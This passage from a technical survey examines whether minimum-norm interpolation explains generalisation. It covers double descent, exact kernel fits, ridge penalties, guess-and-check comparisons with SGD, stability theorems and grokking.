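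Pseudoinverse training became popular again after 2006 as the extreme learning machine. *An analysis of numerical issues in neural training by pseudoinversion* (2015) describes the procedure, which draws the input weights and hidden biases at random and computes the output weights with the pseudoinverse, without further training. The method's developers argued that it should generalise well because it reaches both the smallest training error and the smallest weight norm. *A VEST of the Pseudoinverse Learning Algorithm* (2018) quotes this argument and rejects it. The norm is smallest only among least-squares solutions, so the network can still overfit, and the paper recommends weight decay instead.

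The critic is right, and the developers' argument is weakest for small networks. If there are no more hidden units than training examples, there is usually only one least-squares solution, so it automatically has the smallest norm. This includes the case p = n, where the error peaks.

### Error curves for random features

The peak became widely known when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern double descent and found it on several standard data sets. They fitted weights on fixed features, which were waves with random directions and frequencies. Using 10,000 training images from MNIST, they increased the number of features and chose the minimum-norm solution whenever several solutions fitted the data exactly.

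With 10,000 features, the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the test error fell below that of the best small model. An exact fit with the Gaussian kernel, which is the limit of infinitely many features, did better than any finite number. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features and then fell. Belkin and colleagues found curves of the same shape for photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts. Each curve comes from a single run, because they found the results highly consistent.

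Belkin et al. (2019) attribute the second descent in test error to the norm of the solution. A larger set of features allows more exact fits, some of which have smaller norms and are smoother. In a small illustration, they fitted ten points with a single input variable, using 40 and then 4,000 random ReLU features. Both models fit the points exactly, but the norm, multiplied by the square root of the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159, and the larger model's curve looked smoother. The norm is scaled this way because spreading the same function over 100 times as many features makes the weight vector ten times shorter.

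A theorem in the same paper supports this explanation for labels without noise. Suppose that the target f* has a finite norm in the Gaussian kernel's function space. With high probability, the largest error of any exact fit f is then at most

A exp(−B(n/ln n)^(1/d)) × (‖f*‖ + ‖f‖),

where d is the number of inputs and A and B are positive constants. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest such bound. But for MNIST, where d is 784, the quantity (n/ln n)^(1/d) rises only from about 1.004 at 100 images to 1.009 at 10,000. The bound therefore hardly improves with more data, unless one can replace 784 by a much smaller effective dimension.

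The curves also do not isolate the effect of the minimum-norm rule, because adding features changes both which functions the model can represent and which exact fit has the smallest norm. Separating these effects would require comparing different exact fits that use the same features.

### Exact kernel fits to images

Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model to the 60,000 MNIST training images by solving Kα = y exactly. The kernel matrix K took up 30 gigabytes, but a workstation solved the system in under three minutes. The model had a test error of 1.2%. A republished version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, specifies that they used a Gaussian kernel on the pixels.

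First applying a Gabor wavelet transform, which detects stripes of different widths and orientations, reduced the error to 0.6%. A penalty did not improve the result with or without the transform. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, an exact fit to features from 32,000 random convolutional filters had a test error of 17%, and a penalty reduced it to 15%.

The table compares these results with those of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same photographs, all without data augmentation. The penalty for the networks is weight decay.

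| Model | Features trained? | Test error, no penalty | Test error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on pixels | no | 46% | not given |
| Fully connected network, three hidden layers | yes | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| Random convolutional features, minimum norm | no | 17% | 15% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | yes | 23.9% | 22.6% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | yes | 14.3% | 14.0% |

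Replacing pixels with convolutional features cut the error of the exact fit by 29 percentage points, while the penalty cut it by two. The minimum-norm rule was the same for both sets of features, so it cannot explain the difference in error between them. The similar error rates of kernels and networks also don't show that the networks found minimum-norm solutions, since very different functions can have the same error rate.

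On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that the norm of the solution rose from about 220 for the raw pixels to 390 after the wavelet transform, although the transform halved the error. They concluded that the minimum norm does not predict generalisation and is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

Norms from different feature sets cannot be compared directly, because they depend on how the features are scaled. Norm-based bounds correct for this by multiplying the squared norm by the variance of the features, then dividing by n. The squared norm divided by n is about 0.8 for the pixels and 2.5 for the wavelets. Such a bound would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order unless the variance of the wavelet features were small enough to offset their larger norm.

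Within a single feature set, the norm is more informative. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to build exact fits that generalise badly. One is to centre the Gaussian kernels on random points instead of the training inputs, and the other is to make the model also fit random labels on the test images. Both produce a norm much larger than the minimum. Because these fits were designed to generalise badly, they do not show whether a fit with a norm only slightly above the minimum would predict any worse.

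### Kernel machines with noisy labels

MNIST labels are almost free of noise, so fitting them exactly is a mild test. In *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) studied six real data sets of images, speech and text. The sets had 16,000 to 1.1 million examples, and smaller subsets were used where the direct solution required too much computation or was unstable. They compared the Gaussian kernel with the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), which has a sharp point at x = x′.

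On every data set, the exact fit was the best model or close to it. During iterative training, the test error usually kept falling or levelled off as the training error approached zero, so early stopping helped little or not at all. However, the researchers chose each kernel's width h by cross-validation on a small subset. The results therefore show that a penalty is unnecessary once the kernel suits the data, but an exact fit may still depend on that tuning.

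The noise experiments used two synthetic data sets with 50 features, of which only the first depends on the class. In the easier one, the class means are ten standard deviations apart. Adding 1% label noise raised the norm of the solution more than tenfold, but the test error was about 1%, the best possible. With 10% noise, the exact fit was slightly worse than the best classifier. In the harder data set, the classes overlap, and the best classifier is wrong 15.9% of the time. The exact fit stayed within 5% of the best error, with or without extra noise.

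They then added random labels to two real data sets. On MNIST, 1% noise increased the norm sharply. On the speech data set TIMIT, where even the best systems at the time had error rates above 30%, 10% noise made little difference to the norm. In both cases the test error rose roughly as it would for the best classifier.

These results are compatible with benign overfitting but do not establish it, because at these sample sizes an excess error that tends to zero can look the same as a small one that never disappears. Noise can also make scores less accurate without changing the classification error. For example, if the correct label is 1 and the alternative is −1, noise that moves a score from 0.9 to 0.4 raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.36, but the predicted class is still correct.

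Belkin and colleagues also prove that norm-based theory has trouble with such fits. If the labels are noisy, then with high probability every function that fits them by a fixed margin has a Gaussian-kernel norm of at least

A exp(Bn^(1/d)),

for some positive constants A and B. The proof uses the fact that functions with norm at most R can fit arbitrary labels on at most about (ln R)^d points. Fitting noise on n points requires this number to grow in proportion to n, so ln R must grow at least like n^(1/d). Most earlier bounds on the gap between training and test error grow like a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they tend to infinity.

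With 50 features, though, n^(1/50) rises only from 1.15 at 1,000 examples to 1.25 at 60,000. The norms in the experiments grew quickly with n, but the theorem guarantees little growth over this range unless B is large. The theorem also does not rule out every norm-based explanation, as the sharper bound by Koehler and colleagues shows for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

The last experiment compared how quickly the two kernels fit completely random labels. The table gives the number of passes through the data each model needed to classify every training example correctly.

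| Data set | Laplacian, true labels | Laplacian, random labels | Gaussian, true labels | Gaussian, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 7 | 20 | 873 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 21 | 46 | 1,066 |
| TIMIT | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |

The Laplacian kernel fits noise far more easily, yet the two kernels had similar test errors, even with label noise. How easily a model fits noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it generalises. Belkin and colleagues conclude that the form of the kernel matters more than the optimisation, and suggest that the important feature is that both kernels depend only on the distance between inputs. They also note that, for any function, a kernel's function space contains exact fits to the data that are arbitrarily close to that function on average. Good predictions must therefore come from the exact fit that the minimum-norm rule selects.

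### Gene expression in 64 rats

In genomics, the number of features is often many times the number of examples. Kobak and colleagues analysed the activity levels of 3,116 genes in 64 rats. They used ridge regression to predict ten clinical chemistry measurements, one at a time, and estimated the error by tenfold cross-validation.

With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best, and much smaller ones led to overfitting. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty tested was best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, but the error with almost no penalty was nearly as low. The researchers report the same effect in several other genomics data sets.

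The data set is small, and each round of cross-validation tests on only six or seven rats, so small differences between penalties are uncertain. The ten measurements also come from the same animals, so they are not ten independent confirmations. The safest conclusion is that the minimum-norm solution did about as well as tuned ridge regression for most of the measurements, despite having almost 50 times as many parameters as examples.

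The best penalty was at the edge of the range, so the true optimum might have been zero or even negative, as it was in the researchers' simulation with correlated features. The best penalty in that simulation was −150 with 1,000 features, but it would have been 100 if the features had been uncorrelated and the signal-to-noise ratio the same.

In the simulation, β aligns perfectly with a high-variance direction, which Kobak and colleagues acknowledge never happens in real data. They argue that approximate alignment is common, because regression on only the few highest-variance directions often works well when p is much larger than n. This explanation is plausible for the rat data, but the experiment did not test it directly.

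The other part of their explanation is the theorem that many weak random features act as a ridge penalty. The proof appends q columns of independent random numbers, with mean 0 and variance λ/q, to X. As q grows, this turns XXᵀ into XXᵀ + λI, as a ridge penalty of λ would. The random columns do not have to be independent of X or y.

The theorem helps to explain a 1998 finding by Skurichina and Duin, recounted in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, that adding purely random features could improve a pseudoinverse classifier at p = n. Kobak and colleagues call this an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy".

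Another experiment tested negative penalties on image data. Each training set contained 64 MNIST images, and the model used 2,000 random Fourier features to predict the digit as a number from 0 to 9. Over 100 random training sets, the average error was lowest at a penalty of about −80, but only after leaving out 20 sets whose smallest singular value was too low for penalties near −100. An analyst could apply the same exclusion rule, because the singular values do not depend on the test data. The improvement over a zero penalty was at most a few per cent.

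### Scaling up the minimum-norm solution

A negative penalty is a clumsy remedy for too much shrinkage, because it enlarges the solution most in the weakest directions, where noise does the most damage. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, studies a simpler remedy, which is to multiply the whole minimum-norm solution by a constant c. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best constant is

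c = E[ŵᵀΣβ] / E[ŵᵀΣŵ].

With equal-variance features and no noise, the best c is exactly 1. It is above 1 when β lies mainly in high-variance directions and the noise is not too large.

In the simulation with 1,000 correlated features, the best negative penalty lowers the excess risk only from 0.257 to 0.243. By the same formulas, multiplying the solution by the best constant, about 1.13, lowers the risk to about 0.12. This restores nearly all of the lost signal and increases the variance by less than a third.

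Freeman proves that such improvements occur for Gaussian inputs when p grows faster than n, and also reports them on several real data sets. These results support the view of Kobak and colleagues that minimum-norm solutions can shrink too much, although the experiments use a different remedy. The best constant depends on the unknown β, so Freeman estimates it by splitting the data.

These conclusions also depend on how researchers measure the error. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) derive the best penalty for predicting new noisy labels at the original training inputs. It equals the noise variance times a ratio of two positive sums, so it is always positive when there is noise. A best penalty of zero or below can therefore arise only when the test inputs are new. Timmermans and Alvarez estimate their penalty from the data and find that it also works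 well on new inputs, but they test it only on synthetic data.

Classification experiments cannot detect this kind of over-shrinkage, because multiplying every class's score by the same positive constant does not change which score is highest. The error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would therefore be the same for any c above zero.

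## Experiments on whether small norm explains neural-network generalisation

Researchers can compute the minimum-norm fit for a kernel model but not for a large neural network with all layers trained, so they have to test the role of the norm indirectly. They fix the architecture and training data, use different methods to find weights that fit every training label, and compare the test errors.

If a method that selects weights without regard to their size predicts as well as gradient descent, the optimiser's bias is not needed for that accuracy. A worse result would mean that gradient descent improves generalisation in some way, though not necessarily through a bias towards small norm.

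Some exact fits generalise badly. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* reports that standard image networks can fit random labels on the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Their test error is then 90%, the error rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same networks and optimiser settings predict well. The important question is how common bad fits are when the labels are real.

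### Guessing weights until they fit

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, an early study, compared 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods for training the same convolutional network. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested a method they call guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. They applied it to LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, using 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can fit these training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but the networks found by random guessing had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

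Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why neural networks generalise. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not, so almost any method of finding a fit will find a good one. A related idea is that SGD approximately samples from the functions that random initial weights would produce, restricted to those that fit the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the two ideas make similar predictions.

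The training sets had to be tiny because guessing quickly becomes impractical as they grow. A random classifier fits n two-class labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 images and about 1 in 4 billion for 32.

The result also depended on comparing only networks with similar training losses after normalising the weights. In slides for *Loss landscape is all you need*, the researchers say that SGD would do much better without this restriction, because most random fits have higher losses.

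Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. Training then almost stops while some images are still very close to the boundary. The table gives mean test accuracies for LeNet with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7.

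| Method | Initial weights | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | not applicable | 82.8% |
| SGD | uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | standard (Kaiming) scale | 96.3% |
| SGD | 500 random fits (82.5% accurate) | 95% |

The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the predicted classes of such a ReLU network unchanged.

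The last row is the clearest evidence that the optimiser contributes to generalisation. These networks already classified every training image correctly, and further training cut their mean test error from 17.5% to about 5%. Networks with low test error must therefore occupy a small part of the space of networks that fit the training data, at least for this problem.

Comparing only networks with equal normalised losses also hides some of this benefit, because if SGD generalises better by moving the boundary further from the training images, it also reaches lower losses. Even so, Peleg and Hein found that after a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had losses similar to those of random fits but were more accurate at the same loss.

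### What width and depth change

Peleg and Hein then varied the width of the networks, with LeNets for MNIST ranging from 269 to 43,746 parameters. Networks trained with SGD became more accurate as width increased, while random fits stayed at about the same accuracy, apart from a slight early improvement on CIFAR-10. The probability that random weights fit the data also stayed nearly constant. They found the same pattern in fully connected and residual networks, and they attribute the benefit of width to SGD.

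Adding layers, by contrast, made random fits less accurate, while SGD's accuracy either fell or stayed the same. Since both methods responded similarly, the researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks often do well with more data than these experiments could use.

The narrowest network also has weights that generalise much better than those SGD finds with a few training images. Training it with SGD on 400 images produced weights that still fitted every label and had much higher test accuracy.

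### Random fits with more data

Guess and check cannot handle hundreds of images in ten classes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) avoided this limit by restricting every weight to 1 or −1 and estimating how many weight settings fit the training data at each level of test accuracy.

The method is a random walk that changes a few weights at a time. It is more likely to accept a move towards accuracy levels that seem to contain few weight settings. Each visit to a level raises the estimated number of settings there, which makes further visits less likely. Once the walk visits all levels about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of settings at each level. The longest run took 645 hours.

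The table compares the most common test accuracy among exact fits with the accuracy of gradient-based training on the full training set. It covers the smallest of three architectures, which has 75,958 weights.

| Data set | Training images | Random fits | Gradient training | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
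| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of a study that used larger training sets and found that typical networks that fit the training data often matched or beat SGD.

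How the advantage of gradient training over random fits changes with more data depends partly on how it is measured. The gap between them shrank from 30 to 300 images with all three architectures, in both full-batch and mini-batch training. From 300 to 600 images, it grew in four of the twelve comparisons, and random fits were still 5 to 14 points behind at 600. On MNIST, the ratio of the error rates rose with more data, so by that measure the advantage grew.

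### A problem where random fits fail

Matrix factorisation is a case where gradient descent is provably better than guessing. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the recovery of a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. In its experiments, the unknown matrix is 5 × 5 with rank 1, and there are 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. This is linear regression with 25 unknowns and 15 examples, so the measurements leave ten directions undetermined.

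The matrix is modelled as a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear activation function between them. Alexander and colleagues prove that as the inner matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better at predicting new measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), including the linear one, but not ReLU.

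In the proof, each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small terms, so the entries become independent Gaussian variables. The ten undetermined components are then independent of the 15 measured ones, so fitting the measurements gives no information about them. In this limit, a random fit is the minimum-norm matrix plus random noise in the null space. The minimum-norm matrix has zeros for the ten undetermined components, so on average it predicts better than a random fit.

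But small norm does not explain the success of gradient descent here. If the measurements point in random directions, about 10/25 of the true matrix's squared norm lies in the undetermined directions, and the minimum-norm matrix lacks this part. Gradient descent on the factors, from small initial weights, can recover it because this method is biased towards low-rank matrices. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that guarantees this recovery for two linear layers and suitable measurements. Razin and Cohen's example showed that a bias towards low rank can even drive every norm to infinity.

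### Why most fits might still generalise

Increasing depth reverses the result for random guessing. In a product of many random square matrices, the largest singular value becomes much larger than the others, so the product is close to rank 1. With suitable measurements, any nearly rank-1 matrix that fits them must be close to the true matrix. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability that a random fit has a large error on new measurements falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the depth.

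This theorem assumes linear layers, a true matrix of rank 1 and norm 1, and random products rescaled to norm 1. The architecture therefore already favours the kind of matrix that generated the data. In the experiments, random fits approached the accuracy of gradient descent as depth increased to ten. This also held for two nonlinear activation functions, which the theorem does not cover.

Madhow and Wang (2026) make a more general case for the architecture in *Deep lifts*. They consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D with weights between −M and M, and choose one uniformly at random from all those that fit the data to a given precision. They assume that a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, can closely approximate the true function.

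The large network contains many copies of the smaller one. In each layer, w units perform the smaller network's calculation, while the other units have strongly negative biases and always output zero. The weights leaving these other units can take any value without affecting the output. The weights of the active units can also vary slightly, so the copies fill a positive volume.

Bad networks become rarer as the data set grows. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of new inputs fits n independent examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. For t = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is below 10⁻⁴⁵. With enough data, the volume of good copies therefore exceeds the total volume of bad fits. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which a random fit is wrong is at most of order

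wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors. A smaller network of width 10 and depth 3 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10 gives wdWD = 300,000. The large network has about nine million weights, so the bound can be useful with far fewer examples than parameters. But it says nothing about experiments with 16 or 600 images.

With m corrupted labels, the bound gains a term of order Wdm/n. In the same example, this term alone exceeds 1 if more than one label in 3,000 is corrupted. Random fits can therefore tolerate some noise in theory, but the guarantee weakens quickly in wide networks.

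The copies compute simple functions, but most of their weights can take any value between −M and M, so their norms are far above the minimum. If this account is right, small norm is unnecessary for generalisation because the architecture already maps a large share of the weight settings that fit the training data to simple functions.

The experiments support the optimiser as the explanation for generalisation on small training sets, but the theory gives a reason to expect the architecture to matter more as the amount of data grows. Nobody can run guess and check at the scale where the theory would apply to ordinary networks, and successful training there is compatible with either explanation.

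### Whether the norm predicts test error

Rescaling a layer changes the norm of the weights but not the predicted classes, so the raw norm cannot predict classification accuracy by itself. Researchers therefore divide the outputs by a measure of the network's scale, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether small norm explains generalisation.

Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). Peleg and Hein normalised it by an estimate of the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input. At a fixed normalised loss, the accuracy of random fits rose with width under the weight-based measure but fell under the slope-based one.

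The weight-based measure is unreliable for comparing networks of different widths because it can grow even when the function does not become steeper. A k × k identity matrix passes its input on unchanged, but its Frobenius norm is √k. Making four such layers four times as wide multiplies the product of their norms by 16. Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy, which does not depend on either measure.

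The slope-based measure did agree with test accuracy for SGD, since wider networks had both larger margins and fewer errors. This supports the view that SGD favours functions that change slowly with the input. It does not show that the weights have minimum norm, and the two trends could share another cause.

The networks with binary weights provide a stricter test because each weight is 1 or −1, so every weight vector in the smallest architecture has the same Euclidean norm, √75,958, or about 276. Gradient training still beat typical random fits by 30 points on 30 MNIST images, and a smaller norm of the final weights cannot explain that difference. A norm of the learned function might, but Pakman and colleagues did not measure one.

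Networks with large weight norms can also generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes an optimiser that finds such solutions on tasks where ordinary training generalises only late. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, does not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. In the experiments with random CIFAR-10 labels, the small Inception network and the fully connected networks still fitted every label with weight decay, although AlexNet did not.

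Norms can still appear in valid error bounds. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, study classifiers with one hidden layer. They bound the expected gap between training and test loss by a quantity of order

g²/n + 1/T,

where T is the number of training steps and g is the distance from the initial weights at which some network has a training loss of at most 1/T. The relevant norm is that of the weight change, as in lazy training. Sharpness-aware minimisation evaluates each gradient at a slightly perturbed point, but the theorem allows a perturbation of zero, so it also covers ordinary gradient descent.

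The theorem applies only to enormous networks. Suppose a linear classifier can separate inputs of length at most 1 with a margin of 0.1, and let n and T both be one million. For tanh units started at zero, Sun and Lin's formula gives g = 20 ln(10⁶), or about 276. The term g²/n is then about 0.08, but the theorem requires roughly six trillion hidden units. It explains how distance from initialisation can control test loss, but it does not test whether that distance predicts test loss in practical networks.

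### When minimum-norm deep networks are stable

In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) use stability to study whether a deep network would generalise if training did find the exact fit with the smallest weights. A learning method is stable if replacing one training example rarely changes its prediction on a new input by much. Stable methods have test errors close to their training errors.

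In a deep network, two minimum-norm fits can have very different weights even when their training sets differ by one example. El Harzli and colleagues therefore compare outputs instead of weights. They assume that

- the labels are 1 or −1, and the network has no biases;
- some network fits the data with every layer's Frobenius norm at most B, however large the data set becomes;
- the early layers already form a stable sub-network;
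- the next layer's weight matrix is close to rank 1.

Under these conditions the whole network is stable. A rank-1 layer reduces the early layers' output to a single number. The later ReLU layers can only multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The number cannot be too close to zero, because the later layers would then need large weights to produce the labels 1 and −1, which would conflict with minimum norm. A small change in the early layers' output therefore causes only a limited change in the prediction.

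The low rank is important because minimum norm and a stable sub-network are not enough to make predictions stable. El Harzli and colleagues construct a minimum-norm network whose early layers are stable but whose predictions still change by a fixed amount when one example changes.

For a network with L layers and an exactly rank-1 matrix at layer k, the theorem's bound multiplies the sub-network's instability by a factor of order 1 + B^(2L − k + 1). With B = 2, L = 5 and k = 2, this factor is 513. If the sub-network's output changes by 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 263,000, before accounting for an unspecified constant.

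The theorem also assumes that training finds the smallest-norm fit and that a stable sub-network exists. Other work suggests that minimum-norm and weight-decayed networks tend to have low-rank layers, which makes the second assumption plausible. But gradient descent on nonlinear classifiers has only been proved to reach stationary points, which may not have the smallest norm. The theorem is therefore best read as a list of properties that would make a small norm useful.

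### How far current practice meets the theory's conditions

Networks in current use usually train all their layers, and the features change as they do so. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, describe what then happens to the kernel formula. They start from a theorem by Domingos for gradient descent with very small steps. The output after training is

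f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/n) × the sum over i of ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)ℓᵢ′(t) dt.

Here f₀ is the initial network, Kₜ is the neural tangent kernel for the weights at time t, and ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output. If Kₜ stays constant, we can move it outside the integral. Each training example then has the same coefficient for every new input, as in the minimum-norm formula. If Kₜ changes, an example's influence depends on how its similarity to the new input changes during training. The minimum-norm proof then does not apply, because there is no fixed row space.

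Guo and colleagues extend the formula to mini-batches, momentum and Adam. Their version describes the average output, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It requires smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. They also note that the best networks substantially outperform the corresponding fixed kernels, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' poor results for lazy training.

Large language models also depart from the theory because they do not fit their training text exactly. Developers mostly train them with few passes over the text. An exact fit may not exist, because the same words can have different continuations. A model can match the frequencies of those continuations, but its loss stays above zero, just as no weights could fit both labels 1 and 3 at the same input.

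Pretraining of this kind does not involve a choice among exact fits. The results on early stopping and single passes are more relevant because they describe which directions a model learns first, but they also mainly concern linear models. Repeating the same text many times would bring pretraining closer to an exact fit and make the choice of solution matter more. However, if developers also use weight decay, part of any small norm comes from an explicit penalty. The comparisons with random fits used only small image classifiers and matrices, so they cannot show how much implicit regularisation contributes.

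## Generalisation that comes long after an exact fit

A network's predictions on new inputs can change greatly after it has fitted its training data. In grokking, the training error falls almost to zero early, and the test error drops much later. Power and colleagues named the effect in 2022 after training a small transformer with weight decay on modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number like hours on a clock. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) recount in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that the network quickly fitted the training sums but did poorly on new ones, and much later became almost perfect on both. Researchers have since seen similar delays in image classification and matrix factorisation.

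Grokking is useful evidence about the minimum-norm solution because the training error hardly changes while the test error falls. The improvement has to come from moving between weight settings that fit the training data about equally well.

### Slow decay of the starting weights

With a ridge penalty, each step multiplies the null-space part of the starting weights by 1 − ηλ, so this part decays slowly when ηλ is small. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that this slow decay is enough to cause grokking in linear regression.

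In the earlier run from (4, −2) on the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the weights soon get close to (5, 0) and then drift towards (1, 2). If the true parameters are (1, 2), the prediction at (1, 0) is 4 too high when the drift begins and about 0.04 too high after 4,600 steps. If the true parameters are (5, 0), the same drift turns a nearly perfect prediction into one 4 too low. The drift therefore helps only when the starting point's null-space component is further from the true component than zero is.

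Xu and colleagues assume noiseless labels and random initial weights with variance ν². Let μ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. The row-space error shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − η(μ + λ) per step, so the fit finishes long before the null-space part disappears if λ is much smaller than μ. For Gaussian features of variance 1/p, Xu and colleagues show that the training error stays below ε after at most

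ln(14pν²/ε) / (2ημ) steps,

and that the test error stays above ε for at least

ln((1 − n/p)ν²/(8ε)) / (2.02ηλ) steps.

The standard experiment uses 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = ν = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. The bounds on the two times are about 1,500 and 12,000 steps, while a direct calculation gives roughly 200 and 23,000. Halving λ doubles the second time and barely affects the first. Larger initial weights lengthen both times, but only logarithmically. Starting from zero removes the delay between them.

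The model learns very little about the signal during the delay in this experiment. The true parameter vector has length 1 and each feature has variance 0.001, so always predicting zero would give a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The minimum-norm solution's error is about 0.0009. The test error falls from about 0.9 because the effect of the random initialisation fades. The general theorem also covers targets for which always predicting zero would be inaccurate, but it needs far more data. If the feature vectors and β have length at most 1, the proof requires at least 90 million examples to guarantee a final error near 0.01 with 95% probability.

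The test error in regression also falls smoothly, without the long plateau and sudden jump seen in the best-known grokking curves. Xu and colleagues reproduce the plateau by plotting the share of new inputs whose squared error is below 0.01. That share stays low until most errors are close to the threshold, so some of the suddenness of grokking comes from measuring accuracy instead of a continuous error.

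The delay also appeared in simulations with noisy labels, which the theorem does not cover, and its length hardly depended on the noise level. The researchers also trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 examples of the zero function. The delay depended on weight decay and initial scale much as it did in the linear model, although here, too, training only had to remove the effect of the initial weights.

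### Sliding along the exact fits of a network

In a nonlinear network, which has no fixed null space, the weights that fit the data exactly often form a curved surface. Boursier and colleagues study gradient descent with very small steps and a weak penalty, of strength λ, on the norm of the weights. They prove that the weights first move as if there were no penalty, until they reach this surface. After a time of order 1/λ, the weights begin to move along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

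The theorem assumes a smooth loss and weights that stay bounded, which excludes ReLU networks and classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the surface. The weights may settle at a point where no small move along the surface reduces their norm, even if a solution with a much smaller norm exists elsewhere. The result concerns only the weights, so it does not imply that the test error falls.

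In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues took a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, hid half of its entries and fitted the rest with a product UVᵀ, where U and V are 20 × 10 matrices with random initial weights. With time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the training error was close to zero by time 1, but the test error stayed high until about time 100. By time 10,000, all but three singular values of the product had decayed towards zero, and the hidden entries were correct.

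The relevant norm here is that of the factors U and V. Among all pairs with a given product, the smallest value of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) is the sum of the product's singular values, so shrinking the factors favours low rank. Minimising the norm of the matrix entries directly would have set every missing entry to zero. The late improvement is therefore evidence for favouring small norm only when the matrix is written as a product of factors.

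Researchers disagree about whether grokking needs weight decay. Boursier and colleagues note that classifiers can grok without it, but they know of no such case in regression. Xu and colleagues, however, cite an analysis by Levi and colleagues of grokking in linear regression without weight decay, when there are about as many features as examples. The data then have some very small singular values, and training is slow to correct errors in the corresponding directions. This can explain the delay, because those errors barely affect the training error but can spoil predictions on new data.

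### Test error and distance from the minimum-norm solution

For features of variance 1, the excess risk of any parameter vector w is ‖w − β‖². Every exact fit has the form ŵ + z, with z in the null space. Since ŵ is perpendicular to z, expanding the square gives

excess risk of (ŵ + z) = excess risk of ŵ + ‖z‖² − 2zᵀβ.

If z points in a random direction, the last term averages to zero. The average cost of ending away from the minimum-norm solution is then the squared distance from it. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, combine this with the proportional-limit formula of Hastie and colleagues to get

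‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) + ‖z‖².

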